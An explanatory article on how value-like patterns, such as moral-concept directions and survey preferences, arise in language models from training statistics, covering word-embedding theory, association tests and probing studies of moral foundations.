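# How Value-Like Patterns Arise in Language Models Without Being Programmed

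## How a language model is trained and what counts as a value-like pattern

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that produces text by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers have found regularities in how these models represent values and answer questions about them. Inside a model, the representation of kindness tends to be closer to that of fairness than to that of cruelty. When asked to choose between pairs of outcomes, many models give answers that fit a ranking of those outcomes, and their answers to surveys of human values favor some values over others.

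A value-like pattern is a regular relation among value-laden concepts in a model's internal states, its choices or its text. The term leaves open whether the model holds values as a person does. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models, similarly uses "personality" and "values" to mean systematic patterns of responses, without claiming that a mental state lies behind them.

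### Tokens, loss and hidden states

Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a reply, the program picks one token using these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token produces the same reply to the same prompt, but sampling produces varied replies, so researchers who measure values often ask a model the same question many times.

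The adjustable numbers, or weights, start out random. Training text supplies the right answers, because at each position the actual next token is there to compare with the prediction. The measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss at position t = −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss at that word is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this across the corpus. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training methods, gives the loss for a whole passage as the sum of these losses, so lowering it makes the observed text more probable. The formula has no term for values and applies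 to "cruel" exactly as it does to "the".

A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers. Each token starts as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that places the token as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Training sets these numbers along with the model's other weights, and tokens with related uses tend to end up near one another, so distances and directions in the space reflect relations of meaning. The network then passes each list through a stack of layers, and each layer revises it using the surrounding text. The revised list at a given layer is called a hidden state. The word "right" has the same embedding in "turn right" and "a human right", but its hidden states differ because the layers have mixed in the context. The models examined in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) have 16 layers, and each hidden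 state holds 2,048 numbers.

### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token across a huge corpus of books, articles and websites, and no one labels the text beforehand. The resulting base model continues documents. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers "Paris".

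The later stages use far less material than pretraining. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, Lambert lists roughly 10,000 example answers, comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for a final round of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The later stages also used to take far less computing. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took 147,000 processor-hours, while pretraining its base model took 2.8 million. Reinforcement learning's share of computing has since grown quickly, which matters for any argument that a model's values must come mostly from its pretraining text.

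Three post-training methods recur in the research on values.

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example conversations, usually counting the loss only on the answer and not on the user's question. The model learns to make the tokens of the example answers more probable.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better and the other worse. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both shifts against a fixed reference model.
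- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model generate several answers to one prompt and gives each a reward, either from a second model trained to score answers or from an automatic check. Answers that score above the group's average become more probable, and answers below it less so.

SFT therefore only gives a model examples to imitate, while the other two methods also make particular answers less likely. GRPO also depends on what the model already does, because if every sampled answer to a prompt earns the same reward, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

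### Where a pattern can appear

Researchers can look for value-like patterns in a model's hidden states. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) fed 14 models short scenarios about different moral concerns, such as care or loyalty. For each concern, they averaged the hidden states, subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, and used the difference as a direction. They then ran Reddit posts through the models and measured how far each post's hidden state lay along each direction. The directions separated the posts broadly as human labellers had. The models had no access to the labels, and the measurement did not require them to state any moral opinion.

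Choices between options give a different kind of evidence. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two described states of the world they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. Their 500 outcomes include receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. If a model picks one of these over the other in most samples, regardless of which is listed first, its choices show a value-like pattern, whatever its hidden states look like.

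Free text is the third place, and the closest to ordinary use. A researcher asks the model for advice or a story and scores the values expressed in the reply. Ye and colleagues report that models tend to avoid endorsing hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, when asked about it directly in a questionnaire, but express it in replies to indirect prompts set in a context. A pattern in one of these places is therefore weak evidence for the same pattern in another.

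### What "nobody programmed" can mean

The software contains no rule for any of these patterns. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) contrasts neural networks with the older symbolic approach to AI, in which a programmer writes the steps in order and can trace each one as it runs. A network's behaviour comes from weights that training has adjusted on data, and it is spread across so many weights that nobody can identify a line of code that puts fairness near care.

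Developers still influence the result by selecting the text, writing guidelines for whoever compares the answers, and choosing what earns reward. But a pattern can be unplanned. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that a post-training corpus may hold more opinions from one demographic group than from another even when its developers favour neither, and that the model can pick up the imbalance.

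Other patterns are partly planned, because they are by-products of behaviour that developers intended. Modern assistants score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism in personality tests, which Ye and colleagues attribute to training that favours safe and helpful replies.

Some value-like patterns are fully intended. Anthropic added "character training" to its Claude 3 models to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell, quoted by Lambert, says that staff describe a trait, and the model then generates relevant user questions, answers them and ranks its answers by how well they fit the description. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out intended behaviour at greater length. Even in these cases, the description shapes the training data, and the data shape the weights, without anyone writing a rule that the model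 executes.

Nobody programmed the pattern in any of these cases, but developers intended it in some of them. Outsiders often cannot tell which, because developers of the leading models do not publish their full training process. Lambert calls it a major unknown how much effort they put into making a model follow its published specification.

"Emergent" is also ambiguous. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes two uses of the word in research on language models. An ability may be called emergent because nobody explicitly trained the model for it, or because it is missing in small models and appears, often abruptly, in larger ones. The paper's example of the second use is three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Researchers dispute how abrupt such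 jumps are, because some become smooth curves when the scoring gives partial credit.

An association between kindness and fairness that already exists in a tiny model is emergent in the first sense, because developers did not write it in, but not in the second, because it did not require a larger model. *Utility Engineering* uses both senses, since developers did not write in its "emergent value systems" and these become more coherent as model size increases. Krakauer and colleagues would accept neither use as it stands. They argue that in the study of complex systems, emergence requires a new, coarser description that predicts the whole without tracking the parts, as fluid dynamics describes a flow without following each molecule. They also argue that a claim of emergence has to identify the internal mechanism. By that standard, a coherent ranking of a model's choices would not be enough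 on its own.

### Two yardsticks from psychology

To judge whether a pattern resembles human values, researchers first need an account of how human values relate to one another. Two theories are the basis for most of these comparisons.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values and arranged them in a ring. Neighbouring values share a motive, so a person can pursue both together. Values across the ring conflict, because acting on one tends to frustrate the other. The ten fall into four groups:

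| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |

Hedonism, the tenth value, sits on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement. The theory is useful because it predicts how values relate to one another. People who give unusual weight to power should give less to universalism, which is concern for everyone's welfare, and the farther apart two values are on the ring, the weaker their association should be. A model could rank benevolence highest, as many people do, and still fail this test if its other values did not vary together as predicted.

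Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, holds that moral judgment rests on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty, and a recent revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality. According to Yu and colleagues, the theory predicts an "individualizing" cluster of care and fairness, which protects individuals, and a "binding" cluster of loyalty, authority and sanctity, which holds groups together. Care should therefore lie closer to fairness than to authority. Unlike Schwartz's circle, the theory does not put the clusters at opposite poles, and in human data the foundations correlate with one another. A rival theory reduces moral judgment to a single dimension, perceived harm. If it were right, the directions for the separate foundations should be largely the same.

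Both theories come from research on people. Ye and colleagues compare applying these theories to models with using a questionnaire from one culture in another without checking that its concepts mean the same thing there. If a theory fits a model poorly, that could mean the model's values have no structure, or that they have a structure the theory does not describe.

### Coherence, stability and influence

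Coherence is how well a set of answers fits a single ranking when the questions are all asked the same way. Mazeika and colleagues break it into two requirements. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the answers favour one or treat them as equal. Transitivity means that if the answers favour x over y and y over z, they also favour x over z.

Stability is how far the results stay the same when the wording, language, setting or task changes. A coherent set of answers can still be unstable. For example, a respondent might fill in a questionnaire of paired choices and pick security over benevolence, benevolence over achievement, and security over achievement. A second questionnaire puts the same values into short stories about work, and now she picks achievement over security, security over benevolence, and achievement over benevolence. Each set of answers fits a single ranking and would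 suggest settled priorities on its own, but two of the three choices have reversed and achievement has replaced security at the top.

Ye and colleagues report that a language model's answers within one multiple-choice personality test often agree closely, scoring above 0.8 on Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of such agreement. They also found that results from differently worded versions of a test often did not agree closely.

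Coherence can even be an artefact of the question format. Some models favour whichever option is labelled "A". If a researcher always listed outcomes alphabetically, a model that always answered "A" would produce a perfectly consistent ranking that reflected only alphabetical order. Mazeika and colleagues guard against this by asking each question in both orders and pooling the answers, so that a habit of answering "A" looks like indifference between the outcomes.

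Whether the pattern affects what the model does in other tasks is a separate question. A stable answer on a survey might have no bearing on the advice a model gives or the actions it takes as an agent. Ye and colleagues cite a test comparing what models say with what they do, in which the two were inconsistent across several domains. They also cite work in which personality scores did predict performance on later tasks after a prompt had set the personality.

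A researcher may also be able to read a moral concept from a model's hidden state even though the later layers don't use it. Researchers can check this directly through steering, in which they add a direction to the hidden states while the model runs and test whether the output shifts as predicted. Yu and colleagues did this with their moral directions and found predictable shifts in the models' moral judgments. This is evidence that the directions influence the judgments they tested, but it doesn't show how much the same directions matter when a model writes a news article or a school essay.

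## How predicting text turns word statistics into relations between value words

The training loss has no term for values, but a model lowers it by learning which words tend to appear together. After "She was honest and", for example, "kind" is more likely than "cruel". Because a model cannot store a separate fact for every pair of words, it has to give each word one embedding that works in all the word's contexts. Words with similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. This relies on the distributional hypothesis, the idea in linguistics that a word's contexts reveal much of its meaning.

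Researchers understand this process best in word-embedding models, small predecessors of today's language models. The best known, word2vec (2013), gives each word one fixed embedding and learns only from pairs of words that appear near each other. Its mathematics is simple enough for theorists to trace fully how a corpus produces an arrangement of words.

### From counts to a matrix

The path starts with counting. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, went through English Wikipedia and counted every pair of words up to 16 words apart, giving closer pairs more weight. P(i,j) is the share of all these pairs that consist of words i and j, and P(i) is word i's share of the text. If writers scattered words at random, P(i,j) would equal P(i) times P(j). The co-occurrence ratio compares the real figure with that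 baseline:

ratio r = P(i,j) / (P(i) P(j))

A ratio of 1 means that two words appear together as often as they would by chance, and a ratio of 3 means three times as often. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is zero when the ratio is 1, positive when the words appear together more often than chance, and negative when they do so less often.

PMI has an awkward property. If two words never appear together, the ratio is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so a method that tries to fit PMI closely spends much of its effort on pairs that hardly ever occur. A normalised version avoids this:

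M*(i,j) = (P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½ (P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)))

In terms of the ratio r, this is 2(r − 1)/(r + 1). It stays between −2 and 2, and for ratios near 1 it almost equals PMI. A ratio of 3 gives 1.0, compared with 1.10 for PMI, and a ratio of one half gives −0.67, compared with −0.69.

M* has a row and a column for every word, so the 25,000 words in the Wikipedia study give it 625 million entries. That is far too many for embeddings with a few hundred numbers per word to reproduce exactly. The embeddings have to compress the matrix, and the compression determines which words end up close together.

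Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec would reproduce PMI if its embeddings could be as long as necessary. They did not establish which compressed version it learns when the embeddings are short, as they always are in practice. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a close approximation of word2vec. They replaced its loss with a simpler polynomial, fixed how much weight each pair of words receives, and proved that training then minimises

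‖W Wᵀ − M*‖²

plus a constant. W holds one embedding per row, and W Wᵀ holds the inner product of every two embeddings, which is the sum obtained by multiplying them number by number. Training therefore adjusts the embeddings until their inner products match M* as closely as possible in total squared error.

A standard theorem gives the best solution. Any symmetric matrix is a sum of patterns, its eigenvectors. Each pattern has a score for every word and an overall strength, its eigenvalue. A pattern's contribution to the entry for two words is the product of their scores and the pattern's strength. If each embedding has d numbers, the best fit keeps only the d patterns with the largest positive strengths. A word's coordinate along each of these patterns is its score times the square root of the pattern's strength.

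Stronger patterns also emerge earlier in training. A pattern of strength λ emerges after a time of roughly (1/λ) ln(λ/s²), where s² is its tiny initial size. When Karkada and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, each of the leading patterns corresponded to a recognisable topic. Their simplified model closely matched the real word2vec in the order of learning, in the patterns learned and on standard benchmarks, but the proof covers only the simplified model.

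### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that "honest" appears near "good" at three times the chance rate and near "bad" at half of it, and that "cruel" does the reverse. The entries of M* are then:

| | "good" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "honest" | 1.0 | −0.67 |
| "cruel" | −0.67 | 1.0 |

This table is only part of the full matrix. Its rows are value words and its columns are evaluative words, so each pattern needs one set of scores for the rows and another for the columns. The strengths of such patterns are called singular values. Two patterns are enough to rebuild the table.

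In the stronger pattern, "honest" and "good" have positive scores and "cruel" and "bad" have negative ones. Its singular value is 1 + 0.67 = 1.67. In the weaker pattern, all four words have the same sign, and the singular value is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. Every score is 0.71 in size, so the product of any two is 0.5 or −0.5. Each pattern contributes its singular value times the product of the two words' scores. For "honest" and "good", the contributions are 0.83 and 0.17, which add up to 1.0. For "honest" and "bad", they are −0.83 and 0.17, which add up to −0.67.

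If each word gets only one number, the embedding keeps only the stronger pattern, which places words on a line from bad to good. "Honest" and "good" are at 0.91, and "cruel" and "bad" are at −0.91.

If the word "generous" is added with the same ratios as "honest", it has exactly the same position, even if no sentence in the corpus contains both words. A model can therefore place "kindness" near "fairness" without training on any statement that the two belong together, because both words appear in similar contexts.

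Real text is less tidy, because opposites often appear together. People write "good and bad" and "right or wrong", and the two words also fit the same slots, as in "a good decision" and "a bad decision". Suppose that writers who discuss honesty usually weigh the good against the bad, so that "honest" appears near "bad", and "cruel" near "good", at twice the chance rate instead of half. The two entries of −0.67 become +0.67. The singular values are still 1.67 and 0.33, but the patterns they correspond to have swapped. The stronger pattern now groups all four words as vocabulary for judging people, and the weaker one separates good from bad. An embedding with one number per word would give all four words the same number.

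Language models represent words in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they can keep weak contrasts as well as strong ones. But the plain distance between two words combines weak and strong contrasts, so "bad" may well be one of the closest neighbours of "good". Most tests for value associations therefore measure whether a word is closer to one set of words than to an opposed set.

### Circles, trees and analogies

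With larger vocabularies, the same mathematics can produce shapes. The months of the year form a circle in the hidden states of language models, and the 2026 paper by Karkada and colleagues explains why. In Wikipedia, how often two months appear together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the calendar. January appears with February more than with April, and April with May more than with July. The paper expresses this as

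P(i,j) = P(i) P(j) · C(distance between i and j)

where C is some function of distance alone. The distance is measured along a scale that appears nowhere in the text as such, in this case the time of year.

If the scale is a loop, each row of the months' part of M* is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are pairs of sine and cosine waves. When co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves are the strongest, and the slowest pair completes one cycle per year. A month at angle θ in the calendar therefore has cos θ and sin θ as its two leading coordinates, which put it on a circle. The faster waves add ripples in further dimensions.

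Historical years don't repeat in a cycle, so by the same reasoning they should form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues computed these shapes from word counts and found that they matched well with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that how often two years appear together no longer depends only on the time between them.

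They then removed the statistics that seemed to produce the circle by resetting the entry for every pair of months in the Wikipedia matrix to its chance value. This discarded the information from sentences that name two months. Embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word still arranged the months in a circle, in the right order.

The circle survives because many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so the time of year affects entries throughout the matrix. The seasonal pattern gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, while the deletion changes only the 144 entries that link months to months. Karkada and colleagues found that ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

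The paper tested no moral vocabulary. If value words behave in the same way, the closeness of kindness and fairness would come from thousands of ordinary words such as "shared", "helped", "cheated" and "prison", rather than from sentences that mention both. Deleting every explicit statement about kindness and fairness from a corpus might therefore leave the relation intact. Experiments that alter the pretraining text could test this.

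Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a database that arranges words in trees of categories, where an owl is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal. They found that words closer together in a tree tend to co-occur more, and proved that under this condition the strongest patterns in co-occurrence separate the broadest branches. Among words for organisms, a stronger pattern separates plants from animals, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found the same order in word2vec-style embeddings and in the vectors Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. This held for many WordNet trees, including trees of words for mental activity.

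Earlier researchers had noticed that the vector from a general concept to a specific one is nearly at right angles to the vector for the general concept. They thought models arranged concepts this way because it let them change "bird" to "fish" without disturbing "animal". Nava and Wyart got nearly the same right angles from vectors built from word co-occurrence alone. A neat arrangement of concepts, including moral ones, is therefore weak evidence that the model needs that arrangement for anything.

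Analogies are the third case. In many embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains this by treating each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female. It assumes that each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence ratio by its own factor, whatever the other attributes are. PMI is the logarithm of this ratio, so it becomes a sum with one term per attribute, and each attribute gets its own direction. The step from "man" to "king" is then the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". As with the months, the analogy survives when the word pairs that exemplify it are deleted from the data.

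This extends to values if we also assume that writers' approval works as an attribute, so that praised things share one kind of context and condemned things another. The steps from "dishonest" to "honest" and from "cowardly" to "brave" should then point roughly the same way, which would give embeddings a general direction of approval. The assumption is weakest in treating approval as independent of the subject, since "ruthless" can be a compliment in a report on a tennis final.

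### Could Schwartz's circle come from word statistics?

Schwartz's ring of values, which its proponents describe as a continuum of motives, seems a good candidate for Karkada and colleagues' theory of circles. *Whose Values?* (2025), a study of values in social media, quotes their comparison of the ring to "the circular continuum of colors", and language models do represent hues as a circle. If words for neighbouring values often appeared together, and words for more distant values did so progressively less, the theory would predict a ring in the embeddings.

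Something like the ring exists inside at least one language model. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extracted a direction for each of Schwartz's ten values and found that two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation among them. In those two dimensions, the values clustered roughly by Schwartz's four groups. The study did not examine the training text, so it does not establish what caused this pattern.

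A direct test would compute M* for lists of words that express each value and check whether the entries depend on distance around the ring. No published study seems to have done this with a training corpus. The closest is *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023), which mapped how value words cluster in ChatGPT's replies and compared the map with Schwartz's. ChatGPT had already been through post-training, so its replies cannot show what the corpus contributed, and the ring's origin in word statistics remains an inference.

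Word co-occurrence may not reproduce Schwartz's ring of values, because writers often name conflicting values together, such as freedom and security or ambition and loyalty. The conflict makes them worth discussing. If opposite values appeared together about as often as neighbours, co-occurrence would still depend only on distance around the ring, but the strongest wave would complete two cycles around it and give opposite points the same coordinates. Power would have the same position as universalism, and the leading dimensions would not show the ring Schwartz describes.

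Ambiguous words are another obstacle. In the study of months, the embedding of "May" was out of place because "may" is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the circle. "Power" and "security" also have common uses unrelated to values, such as in articles about electricity and software.

Schwartz also derived his ring from survey ratings rather than text. In his original study, 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries rated the importance of 56 items, and two values are close together on the ring when the same people tend to rate both highly. Text would reproduce this arrangement only if people's priorities affect which words they use together. That is plausible, since a writer who cares about tradition probably also mentions obedience and faith, but someone would have to measure it.

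### Early tests for human associations

Researchers found human attitudes in embeddings well before this theory existed. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of how quickly people pair concepts, to word embeddings. Most people taking the original test are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed.

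The version for embeddings replaces reaction time with the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a word w, a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant ones, the association is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects:

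d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made embeddings from GloVe, a method similar to word2vec, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The embeddings associated pleasant words more with flowers than with insects, with an effect size of 1.50, compared with 1.35 in a study of 32 people. They also associated pleasant words more with musical instruments than with weapons (1.53, compared with 1.66 in people). Pleasant words were closer to European-American names than to African-American names (1.41), and career words were closer to male names than to female names (1.81). The team replicated every human association they tested, but warned that the effect sizes are not comparable with those from people because the "subjects" in their test are words.

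Pilot work had made similar comparisons with raw co-occurrence counts and found much weaker results. The theory of leading patterns suggests that this is because an embedding keeps the contrasts that run through the whole vocabulary and drops much of the noise in individual word pairs. An attitude that shows only faintly in any one pair then becomes easy to measure.

A weakness of the test is that it measures only a difference between differences. *ML-EAT* (2024), which proposes a more detailed version, re-examined the association of young people's names with pleasant words and old people's names with unpleasant ones. The effect size was large, at 1.21, yet both groups of names were closer to the pleasant words, the young names more so. A large score can therefore lead readers to assume wrongly that one group is closer to the unpleasant words.

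Flowers and insects are matters of taste. The Moral Choice Machine, which Sophie Jentzsch and colleagues introduced in 2019, applied the same idea to right and wrong. It uses an encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one embedding, and compares a question such as "Should I kill people?" with two opposite answers:

bias = cos(yes-answer, question) − cos(no-answer, question)

A positive result means the question lies closer to "Yes, you should". An action's moral score is the average result over ten differently worded questions. In *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) ran the method with two encoders, the Universal Sentence Encoder and a version of BERT, a Google model that learned to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia. The scores correlated with the word association test at 0.73 for the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.88 for BERT, where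 1 is perfect agreement.

These correlations compare two measures derived from text, not a measure with human ratings. The choice of verbs also made agreement easier, because the list consisted of those with the most positive and the most negative associations. Neither encoder had learned from raw text alone. The first had some supervised training, and the BERT version had been adapted to make sentence embeddings comparable.

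Two years later, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) made the comparison with people in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They put selected verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions, computed BERT's embeddings of them, and found the single direction along which the embeddings differed most. This "moral direction" accounted for 25.64% of the variation. Any phrase can then be scored by its position along it, with no further training.

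They asked 29 students, and then 234 people online, to answer yes or no to 117 questions about actions. BERT's scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the online answers at 0.79. Some of the scores, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, show what lies behind those figures:

| Action | BERT | Students | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
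| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

BERT scores killing time differently from killing people, so its score does not depend on the verb alone. However, it gives helping old people a nearly neutral score and rates eating meat about as badly as stealing. The correlation is high mostly because BERT classifies the clear cases correctly as good or bad.

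The direction also depends on the verbs that define it. When Schramowski and colleagues repeated the procedure with random sets of verbs, the main direction accounted for only 14.73% of the variation on average, and its correlation with human answers was moderate or absent. Researchers can therefore find moral approval in BERT by starting from verbs that differ in it, but it is not simply the main way in which BERT's embeddings of actions vary.

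The team also used BERT's score along the moral direction to filter the words that GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, could choose next. The filter reduced the share of test prompts that drew at least one highly toxic continuation from 9.82% to 1.17%. Because the score came from a separate model, this result does not show that GPT-2 used any such direction in its own predictions. Later work looks for moral directions inside the models that produce the text.

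### What word pairs leave out

The mathematical results above all concern models that learn from pairs of words, but a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, predicts each token from everything before it. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the analysis to a simplified model of next-token training and also finds that concepts emerge as the principal components, or leading patterns, of the statistics in the training data. Other studies have found that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complex ones. Pairwise statistics may therefore give a transformer's value concepts their initial arrangement, which later training refines. Nobody has yet extended the proofs to the training of a full transformer.

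Counts of word pairs ignore order and grammar. "The honest man pitied the cruel man" and "the cruel man pitied the honest man" contribute the same pairs despite their different meanings. The counts also ignore negation, so "honesty is not good for business" strengthens the link between "honesty" and "good". Such errors may largely cancel out over a large corpus. But in a single conversation, word order and negation determine what a sentence means, and a transformer has to account for them correctly to predict the next word.

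Unlike a hidden state, a fixed embedding also cannot change with context. In the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, "May" falls in its correct position among the months when the prompt makes clear it is a month, and the circle of months becomes more regular from layer to layer. Explaining how a model represents values in use therefore requires hidden states, which word counts cannot supply.

The largest gap in word-pair counts is that they don't record who is speaking. A corpus contains sermons and villains' speeches, and both may use "mercy" and "weakness" close together. The matrix has one entry for that pair, averaged over every author and character. A transformer can use the preceding text to give "weakness" a high probability after "Mercy is" in a tyrant's monologue and a low one in a sermon. Both predictions are correct, though they reflect different attitudes to mercy. When a user asks a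 chatbot directly whether mercy is a weakness, the answer depends on which kind of speaker the model continues as, and word-pair counts don't determine that.

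## How moral concepts are arranged inside large language models

Schramowski and colleagues found a single moral direction in BERT, running from bad to good. Two studies from 2026 looked for a separate direction for each moral foundation in models that write text. Both found such directions in the hidden states, and their results were broadly similar on which foundations lie close together. This grouping differs from the one that moral foundations theory predicts. It is much less certain that the directions affect what a model does.

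### Finding a direction and testing it

A linear probe is a small classifier with one weight for each number in a hidden state. The researcher runs labelled sentences through the language model, without changing the model, and records a hidden state h for each. The probe then computes

score = w · h + b

Here w · h is the inner product of the two lists, and b is a constant. A standard formula turns the score into a probability that the sentence is, for example, about fairness. Training adjusts w and b to lower the same kind of loss used in next-token prediction, with the correct label in place of the next token. If the probe does well on sentences left out of training, a weighted sum can extract the concept from the hidden states.

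The weights w also define a direction, the one along which the score rises fastest. The cosine between two probes' directions measures how closely two concepts are related. Suppose that hidden states had only three numbers, and that the probes ended up with the weights (1, 2, 2) for care and (2, −1, 2) for fairness. Then

cos = (1×2 + 2×(−1) + 2×2) / (√(1² + 2² + 2²) × √(2² + (−1)² + 2²)) = 4 / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.44

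Moving a hidden state along the care direction also raises its fairness score, but less than half as much as moving it the same distance along the fairness direction. In a real model, even smaller cosines are informative, because two random directions in 2,048 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

Probes only read a hidden state h, whereas steering changes it to h + αv for some direction v and number α. A negative α should have the opposite effect to a positive one. Ablation removes the component of h along v. If v has length 1, h becomes h − (h · v)v, and the researcher checks what the model can no longer do.

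### How the two studies worked

Yu and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights, each in a base and a post-trained version. They started with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence scenarios that psychologists use in research. They then used GPT-5 mini to write more in the same style, which human experts reviewed, until each of the five moral foundations had about 200 scenarios. Another set, describing breaches of convention such as odd but harmless behaviour, served as a baseline. They averaged the hidden states at the last token of each scenario.

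These directions worked only modestly on the Reddit posts that people had labelled. The score is the chance that a random post about a foundation lies further along its direction than a random non-moral post, so guessing would score 0.5. The median score across the seven base models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from each model's best layer, which was chosen using the same posts.

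Orion Reblitz-Richardson's *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* used probes on three base models from the research institute Ai2. OLMo-2 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B have 16 layers each, and OLMo-2 7B has 32. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only some parts of the network. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 40 sentence pairs for each of six moral foundations, including liberty, and automatic filters checked them. Each pair contained a moral sentence and a matched neutral one, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". For each foundation, 32 pairs were used to train the probe and eight to test it.

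Every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, but with only 16 test sentences, the true accuracy could be as low as 79%. The pairs are also a far easier test than Reddit posts, which differ in many ways besides their moral content.

### Which foundations lie close together

At layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, the cosines between the six directions were:

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
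|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

The cosines between pairs of moral concepts are all positive, with a mean of 0.26. Loyalty and authority are the closest pair, and fairness is slightly closer to authority than to care. Care and sanctity have the lowest average cosines with the other concepts.

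Yu and colleagues found much the same arrangement with different models, sentences and methods. They measured the distance between posts about two foundations, in units of the spread within each group. Loyalty and authority were very close together in all 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12, and sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the distance from authority was 0.07 for loyalty and 0.82 for sanctity. Because the studies agree, the arrangement is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset.

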